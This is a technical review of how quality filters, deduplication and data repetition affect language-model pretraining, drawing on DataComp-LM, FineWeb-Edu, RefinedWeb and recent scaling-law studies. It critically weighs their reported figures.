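Li and colleagues built a standard test for comparing filters. Participants choose documents from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, train a model on them with a fixed recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. The test has five sizes, from a 412-million-parameter model trained on 8.2 billion tokens to a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion.

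In one experiment, they started with text that had already gone through RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication, and applied different learned filters and other selection methods to it. These are the scores on the 22 tasks for models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are most likely to link to | 26.1 |
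| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier that uses embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 good examples and as many random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with model-written answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when trained on pages this classifier selected, compared with 35.7 when the classifier's good examples came from Wikipedia instead. The score of 41.0 came from keeping the top 10% of pages, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7.

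They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly of this filtered text, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2%, but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

The RefinedWeb experiments show that rules and deduplication can improve web text as training data without a quality classifier. Penedo and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each stage of their pipeline. Average accuracy on six tasks was 52.7% on English text without further filtering, 54.3% after the rules and 56.2% after deduplication. Training on The Pile, whose creators chose sources they considered good, gave 53.4%. With 3-billion-parameter models, the rules added 0.8 points rather than 1.6, and the final dataset still beat The Pile.

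Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu with a different kind of classifier. They used Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that focused on primary and middle-school teaching to avoid favouring very technical pages. Running that model on 15 trillion tokens would be far too expensive, so they trained a small model to predict its ratings and kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. Running the small model still took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

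Newer tests also found that filtering helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens. Models trained on text selected with a language model's quality ratings did better on eight tasks than those trained on a random sample from the same web datasets. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on text that a German pipeline had rejected did worse on German tasks than one trained on the text it had kept. However, these runs were all far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text.

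### What a quality classifier measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the usual explanation for these results, that the classifier finds web pages resembling the good examples, is mostly wrong.

They used the standard method. A simple classifier learned from the documents' embeddings to tell a small good set from a web dataset, given equal numbers of documents from both. Its score is the estimated probability that a document came from the good set. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the good set, and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the web dataset. A perfect classifier would give the score

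$$s(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

The score depends only on the ratio r, so a document can rank high because it is common in the good set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose the good set consists of clear answers to questions. Document A is a shop's list of frequently asked questions. Its probability is 8 in a billion under the good set and 16 in a billion under the web dataset, so its ratio is 0.5 and its score is 0.33. Document B explains why ice floats. Its probabilities are 2 in a billion and 0.2 in a billion, so its ratio is 10 and its score is 0.91. Document A is four times as likely as B under the good set, but it ranks lower because text like it is much more common on the web.

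Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected with increasingly strict filters. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the filters became stricter. But for every good set except the ARC questions themselves, the models became better at predicting the good set at first and then got worse. They should have improved steadily if the filters had worked by finding text like the good set. With two of the good sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

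Splitting one good set into ten parts by classifier score explained the result. Stricter filters improved predictions on the highest-scoring part but made them much worse on the lowest-scoring part, which looks more like ordinary web text. In effect, the classifier filters the good set as well as the web, and the part it scores highest happens to be closer to the benchmarks.

They also tried a method designed to reproduce the good set's mixture of text. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, models trained on text this method chose predicted the good set better than models trained on text the classifier chose, but scored lower on benchmarks.

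Nait Saada and colleagues claim that filtered web text can be better than the good set itself, even when the good set is large enough to train on. Real good sets are too small to test this, so they made a large one from the top 20% of web text, as ranked by a classifier based on OpenOrca. They then used this text as the good set for a second classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of its selection. That model scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the 20%. Because the good set was itself filtered web text, this result compares a strict filter with a looser one and doesn't show that filtered web text beats a large collection of carefully edited writing.

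Other results do support something close to the broader claim. Models trained on RefinedWeb, which contains only web pages, outperformed models trained on The Pile. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other reputable sources. This raised the 22-task score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest was C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest was their own filtered web text.

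Even so, classifier scores don't measure quality in any general sense. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that one dataset is cleaner than another if models trained on it predict even the dirtier dataset better than models trained on the dirtier dataset do. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling its tokens, but not when they ranked documents by classifier score. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5% did, possibly because the middling documents were more varied.

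### Filters tuned to benchmarks

In 2021, Leo Gao reported that very aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. He applied Goodhart's law to data filtering: a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A classifier score measures quality only roughly, so a very strict filter may select text that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

One such error involves document length. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages, gave short documents higher scores. Changing the length of the good examples did not solve the problem, which disappeared only when the web pages in the classifier's training data were also short.

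Developers choose filters by benchmark scores, which are a rough measure of usefulness. The examples of good text in DataComp-LM are mostly answers and explanations, and many of the tests are questions. In Nait Saada's experiments, the best filter for the ARC questions used those questions as the good set, and no good set was best on every test. Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as a compromise between knowledge tests and others, such as HellaSwag. Ettinger and colleagues got a different mixture of topics for Olmo 3 depending on whether they optimised for general questions, mathematics or code.

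Some of the gains carry over to other tests. When Li and colleagues removed MMLU questions that they found in their training text, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, so the model had not simply memorised them. After fine-tuning on public example answers, their larger model scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended replies. Gemma scored 10.4 and Llama 3 scored 22.9.

The Olmo team held out four benchmarks until the model was finished. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 beat Marin, another fully open model of that size, on all four. But in mathematics, it led by 12.6 points on the tests the team had used during development and by only 2.9 on the held-out test. This difference shows how much the choice of tests can make a dataset look better than it is, though the web filter may have little to do with it, since midtraining included problems modelled on one of the development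 tests.

### What filters remove besides junk

A document's style also affects the score a classifier gives it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two classifiers from Nvidia showed larger increases. Scores rose in all 26 topics they examined. At the usual threshold of 3, each of the three classifiers would have rejected roughly 5% to 7% of the originals but accepted the rewritten versions, so someone could use the same method to get propaganda into a training set.

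Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifiers learned from. Three human raters scored each of 100 documents using the language model's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. Rewriting may also make a page easier to learn from, which would partly justify a higher score, but they didn't test this by training models on the rewritten text.

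However, Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data, so humans are not an obvious replacement for the language model.

Filters also change the mix of topics in a dataset. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while models trained on FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English, and 4chan and other forums known for abusive content. The filter therefore makes a model less familiar with a dialect as well as with hate speech. These differences don't show exactly which writers the filter removed, but they suggest that an "educational" score counts against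 informal writing in general.

The RefinedWeb team avoided quality classifiers for this reason. They cited earlier evidence that heavy filtering can disproportionately affect minorities, and used only rules, a language classifier and a blocklist of web addresses. But rules also have biases, as the lost mathematics pages show.

Olmo 3's developers dealt with the topic problem by ranking each page only against others on the same topic, so a travel page doesn't have to outrank science pages to be kept. They then increased the share of science and software because that improved test scores. Ranking within topics doesn't correct for dialect, since a formal page about cooking can still outrank an equally useful informal one.

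### Choosing a filter with small trial runs

Comparing filters on small models is useful only if the ranking holds for large ones. Li and colleagues tested this with ten datasets. Scores from 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from 412-million-parameter models and 0.96 with scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models. The smallest run takes about 26 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and the largest in this comparison takes about 3,700 hours.

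Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that such tests are flawed because they use the same training settings for every dataset. This seems fair, but the team that trains the final model will adjust the settings to suit the data. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, the filtered dataset from DataComp-LM, and on a version with stricter limits on repetition. DCLM was better at one ordinary learning rate, but raising the rate slightly reversed the ranking.

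A single update shows why this can happen. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation text, and H the curvature of the validation loss. The update changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{val} \approx -\eta\, g_{val}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{T}Hg$$

The first term measures whether the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second measures the effect of overshooting on a curved surface. Because the second term grows with the square of the learning rate η, it can reverse the ranking of two datasets at an ordinary rate but almost vanishes at a tiny one.

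Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared 23 datasets that differed in sources, filters and deduplication, and tuned the settings of the larger models separately for each dataset. At ordinary learning rates, the small models' rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with those of a larger model. At tiny learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried.

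Li and colleagues had concluded, more reassuringly, that improvements from better data are largely independent of training settings. The two findings are compatible if small runs can distinguish a very good dataset from a very bad one but are less reliable for comparing datasets of similar quality. A developer choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier is usually comparing similar datasets.

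At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data are to the validation text, so a poor choice of validation text will still lead to a poor choice of filter. The experiments also covered only models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on data they saw once.

Very small models also do no better than chance on many benchmarks, so for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how well small models predicted the text of correct answers. They used this measure on models with 30 million parameters to choose the mixture of web topics, then checked the result on models with 1 billion. Predictions improved on average but got worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

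## Repeating good data instead of adding worse data

A developer who used only FineWeb-Edu would have to go through its 1.3 trillion tokens about 25 times to train on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4 did. The developer could instead loosen the filter and let in worse text. The better choice depends on how quickly text loses its training value with repetition and how much worse the extra text is.

### How much text there is

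Many papers on the subject take their estimates of the supply of text from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Villalobos's group estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each, their median estimate for the indexed web was 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl at about 130 trillion and the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, at about 3,100 trillion.

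Much of this text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the total by 2 to 5 to allow for repetition, giving an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This well-known figure therefore counts each page several times and corresponds to about 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. Educating Silicon's blog post *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a similar rough guess of 60 to 160 trillion for all high-quality web text.

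In 2024, the largest training sets typically had about 10 trillion tokens, though Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek-V4's total is well below this, but undisclosed training sets may be larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that developers would use up the effective stock between 2026 and 2032.

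*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. People also write a shrinking share of the new text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026), cited by the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship in 35% of newly published web pages.

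A developer who wants only the best text in one language runs out much sooner. For *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. The top 5% of that is only about 185 billion tokens.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), some for hundreds of epochs (full passes over the dataset). They repeated the whole dataset evenly, whereas accidental duplicates repeat some pages far more than others.

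Their formula assumes that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction δ of what it hasn't yet learned from the text, so each pass is worth 1 − δ times as much as the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^R U$$

For small δ, this sum is close to

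$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right),\qquad R^*=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

D' then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. A fit to 182 of the runs gave an R* of about 15.4, which means a δ of about 0.06. For four epochs, R is 3 and D' is U + 15.4U(1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7U. These are the values for longer training:

| Epochs | Worth in passes of fresh data | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh data |
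|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 58% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

A direct comparison also supports the result for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried other ways to stretch a limited supply of text. Replacing up to half of it with Python code didn't lower the average score on 19 language tasks. Scores improved when they kept only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it about twice.

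The formula's one serious flaw is that D' can only rise with R, so in the formula an extra pass can be useless but not harmful. In practice, some runs got worse with more epochs. Muennighoff's group excluded from the fit most of the runs where they could identify this problem, and they expected better training settings to prevent it.

### When another pass does harm

A model overfits when it keeps getting better at predicting its training text but gets worse on new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, gave overfitting its own term in the formula. In its simplest form, the loss is

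$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{b}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Repeated tokens count as fully as new ones in the data term, but each repeat adds a penalty, which is larger for big models and small datasets. The constant P sets its size. A more flexible version raises R, N and U to fitted powers. With the constants that Lovelace's group published for that version, these are the two terms that change with repetition, for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

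| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight epochs are about the best this model can do, and sixteen are worse than four.

When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the older formula to their own runs, they got an R* of 7.8 instead of 15.4. With that value, four epochs would still be worth about 3.5 passes of fresh data, but forty would be worth only 8.7. Even with the new constant, the older formula explained 58% of the variation in loss among runs with repetition, while the simplest version of the penalty explained 95%.

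The two groups also disagree about how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting more of it into extra epochs than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs, because in their fit the penalty grows faster with the number of repeats than with model size. They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the earlier work, which came from Hoffmann's runs rather than Muennighoff's own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Constants fitted to Muennighoff's runs explained 99%, and with them the older formula also favors larger models.

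They then trained the model each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. The older formula's model, with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs, reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula's model, with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs, reached 17.7. This is fairly strong evidence for the new formula at small scale. However, the formula is based on runs with at most about 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs, so its exact constants may not hold for commercial models.

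### Weight decay and unlimited compute

Developers can reduce the harm from repetition by raising the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. If w is a parameter, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and u the usual update, then

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta u$$

In Lovelace's runs, the learning rate peaked at 0.0002 and the standard weight decay was 0.1, so weight decay shrank each parameter by at most 0.002% per update. Over many updates, a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it in the same direction. This probably makes it harder for a model to memorise individual pages.

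Raising the weight decay to 1.0 cut the constant P by about 70%, but it made models worse when they saw the data only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the higher setting began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. At about three times that compute, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from just 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs. With a weight decay about 30 times higher, larger models kept improving, and the loss followed

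$$L = 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is in billions of parameters. On this fit, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than training one large model. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on the same text, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data. Three such models together already had a loss below 3.43. With an unlimited number of models, the estimated loss was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the group rather than for a single model. Averaging may help because the models learn different features of the same text. The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

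Running eight models for every answer would take a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the improvement. The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold at scale. The experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4 used, and the claim that the savings persist with more data is an extrapolation. In a test closer to practice, Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained model further on mathematical text. Repeating 4 billion tokens and averaging several models gave better results than ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens of the dataset.

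### Ten passes over the best tenth

All these experiments compare repeated text with fresh text of the same quality, but a developer choosing a filter has to compare repeated good text with fresh text that is worse. Fang and colleagues made this second comparison using DCLM and the dataset a classifier selected it from, which is ten times larger. By Muennighoff's formula, ten passes over a tenth of the text are worth 78% of one pass over the same total amount of fresh text. Each filtered token would therefore have to be worth about 28% more than an unfiltered one for ten passes over the filtered text to match one pass over the full dataset.

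They were worth more than that. At several compute budgets, ten epochs of DCLM beat one epoch of the full dataset, as long as the researchers raised the weight decay. The lead was larger still on MMLU. These are the scores on the usual 22 tasks, here out of 1 rather than 100, for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM in total:

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
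|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At ten epochs, doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost to repetition. The default was best for a single epoch. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs.

Repetition was safest for models trained on many tokens per parameter. When there were too few unique tokens for the model's size, repeating DCLM could give worse results than a single pass over the larger dataset. Better datasets didn't hold up to more repetition than worse ones. Their advantage was that they gave better results to begin with. Fang and colleagues expect that with far more compute, repeating the larger dataset a few times would beat repeating DCLM many times, so their result doesn't settle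 how strictly to filter data for the largest runs.

### Mixing repeated text with fresh text

Developers can also repeat only the best text and fill the rest of the run with fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on such mixtures. If a share h of all D training tokens comes from a scarce source with T unique tokens, the model goes through that source hD/T times.

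In one setting, the scarce source was 50 million tokens of German and the rest was English web text. A 539-million-parameter model trained on about 54 billion tokens predicted German best when German made up 1.9% of the mixture, or about 20 passes through the German text. Across Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, several times the four that many developers treat as a limit. They think the steady supply of fresh text keeps the model from overfitting. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but reached a lower loss before that point.

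The same study shows that a filter can be too strict. Sedova and colleagues set aside 26 million tokens from the top 1% of web documents, as ranked by the DCLM classifier, and compared them with larger sets from the top 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5% set did best early in training, but the top 10% set overtook it after about 5 billion tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% set had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%.

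This fits with Fang's result because the amount of repetition differed so much. If the top 1% makes up even a tenth of a 30-billion-token mixture, the model goes through it about 115 times, whereas Fang's models went through DCLM at most ten times. Repetition may not explain the whole gap, though, because Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the classifier's own training examples, and Nait Saada and colleagues had found that very strict filters can make models worse at predicting such examples.

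Liu and colleagues looked for the best mixture of data from several quality tiers. They compared two models with 850 million parameters, one trained on the top 5% of documents about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two did about equally well at first, but the one with more repetition ended with a higher loss. The mixtures also differed in their lower tiers, so the gap may not be due to repetition alone.

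Their formula gives each tier its own value per token and lets the benefit from a tier level off as training repeats it. Fitted to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion with an average error of 0.15%. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the best mixture it produced took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents, 49% from the next 15% and 1% from the tier below. That is about ten passes over the top tier and three over the next. The model trained on this mixture beat models trained on four others.

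### Why small trials give the wrong mixture

Suppose a full training run would go through a good dataset 16 times. A trial with the same mixture but a sixteenth of the tokens goes through it only once. Because the trial doesn't repeat the good text, a mixture with far too much of it for the full run looks best.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how large this error can be. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with fresh web text and looked for the mixture that best predicted other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with about a sixteenth of the tokens got the share of web text wrong by 85 percentage points. They then cut the datasets to a sixteenth of their size as well, so that the trial repeated the Wikipedia articles as often as the full run would. The error fell to 10 points. With biomedical abstracts,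 the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

The correction doesn't always help. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it increased the error from 25 to 55 points. Longer trials can also solve the problem without the correction. Extrapolating from four uncorrected trials, the longest about half the length of the full run, reduced the error for the largest model to 1.4 points. However, these trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

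Trials of quality filters can mislead in the same way. In a short trial, even a very strict filter leaves enough text for a single pass, so it can produce a better model than a looser filter there but a worse one in a full run that has to repeat the same text dozens of times.

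## How the best filter changes with the compute budget

Whether a strict filter beats a loose one depends on how much text a developer can choose from and how much compute they have to train on it. In the most extreme test so far, large models with enough training did best on unfiltered web text. For the web as a whole, though, reaching that point would take far more compute than any current training run uses.

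### Early evidence from image models

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that which examples are best to keep depends on how many there are. They analysed the perceptron, a simple network that sorts inputs into two classes by placing a flat boundary between them. In their setup, one perceptron labels random inputs and a second learns the boundary from a selection of them. Inputs are harder to classify the closer they are to the boundary. With few examples per parameter, the second perceptron did better when trained on easy inputs, because it first has to find roughly where the boundary lies. With many, it did better when trained on hard inputs, which show the boundary's exact position. They found the same reversal when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

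Without selection, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If a developer keeps a fixed share of the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to that slower rate. To sustain the exponential decline, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the collection grows. This supports stricter filters on larger collections, but it assumes that every label is correct. A web page may be hard for a model to predict because it is informative or because it is garbage.

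More compute has the opposite effect when the collection stays the same size. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions fitted their images best. When models trained on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, models trained on the unfiltered pool were more accurate. By then, a model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the whole pool.

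To predict where such crossings occur, they split the pool into tiers by quality and gave each tier a utility u, the exponent that sets how fast error falls as the model sees more of it. The best tier had a utility of 0.18 and the fourth-best 0.10. Repetition reduces the utility, so that on pass k + 1 it is

$$u_{k+1}=u\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where τ is the number of passes that halves it. After four passes, the best tier was worth less than fresh pairs from the fourth. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the formula favoured the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer ones.

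These thresholds may not carry over to larger pools. CLIP models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the unfiltered pool might need much longer to catch up.

### Filters change the slope of the scaling law

The ranking of filters can change even when a model never sees a page twice. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from about 3 trillion English tokens of Common Crawl. Fourteen are filtered versions and nine contain text that a model rewrote. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, for a single pass each, and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each dataset. They measured loss on held-out web text and on English text from The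 Pile.

If better data simply made each token worth more, a filter would change only the data term of the formula. In these fits, every constant changed. The rows below add one filter at a time, with A and a belonging to the size term and B and b to the data term:

| Dataset | A | a | B | b | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| After removing offensive pages | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
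| After also removing pages with code or placeholder text | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| After also removing exact copies | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Removing offensive pages raised the exponent a, so the size term shrinks faster as models grow. But it also made A six times larger and lowered b, so adding data reduces the loss more slowly. Because the exponents differ, the loss curves of two datasets can cross, and Ardalani and colleagues found many cases where they do. The best dataset for a given compute budget may not be the best when the limit is model size or the number of tokens.

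The best way to spend compute changes as well. For a budget C = 6ND, minimising the formula gives a best number of tokens per parameter that grows in proportion to

$$C^{(a-b)/(a+b)}$$

On the starting text, ten times the compute raises this number by about 11%. After offensive pages are removed, the same increase in compute raises it about 2.5-fold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At that compute, the best number of parameters differed by up to 14-fold between datasets, and the best number of tokens by up to 13-fold. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore differed by up to 182-fold, so a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter may be badly wrong for some datasets.

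The projected compute savings from deduplication are similarly large. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text, yet the fitted curves imply that a developer could reach the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. The loosest matching, which removed pages with a similarity of 0.7 or more, gave a projected 300-fold saving. But Ardalani and colleagues also put the loosest matching at ten times the efficiency of exact matching, which would make the total saving 1,000-fold. This inconsistency may arise because the gap between two curves depends on where it is measured.

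There are stronger reasons to distrust the exact figures. The constant E is the loss of a perfect predictor, so it can't be lower than the unpredictability of the test text, whatever text the model trained on. An E of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model typically gives the right next token a probability of 95%. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an E of 1.82, which corresponds to 16%. The projections are also sensitive to E. On the fitted curve for exact deduplication, raising E from 0.05 to 0.50 and changing nothing else multiplies the compute needed for a loss of 2 by about 11.

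The scale of the constants is also odd. For the text before deduplication, they predict a loss of about 10 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, which is not far below the 11.8 that random guessing among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give. The figures may be perplexities instead of losses, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so an E of 0.05 would still be impossible.

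Ardalani and colleagues examined this problem across 299 combinations of training and test text, and the ordinary fit gave an E below 0.1 in 59% of them. Adding a penalty that pulled E towards a theoretical minimum reduced the share to 3.3%, and the differences between filters persisted. This is good evidence that filters change the slopes of the scaling law, but the 100-fold and 300-fold savings are much less certain. The filtering experiments used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, which requires about a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

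### When no filter is the best filter

For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked how good a model can get from a given dataset if compute is no object. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human judgement. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl text, and made five filtered versions:

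| Filter | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for increasing numbers of passes, and adjusted the weight decay to limit overfitting. They mainly measured the average loss on three collections of fairly clean English text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. This measure puts models trained on the unfiltered sample at a disadvantage, because most of that sample fails the English filter.

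With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it became the best after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text. But the 15-million-parameter model still did worse on the unfiltered sample than on any of the four looser filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, and the gap didn't seem likely to close. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

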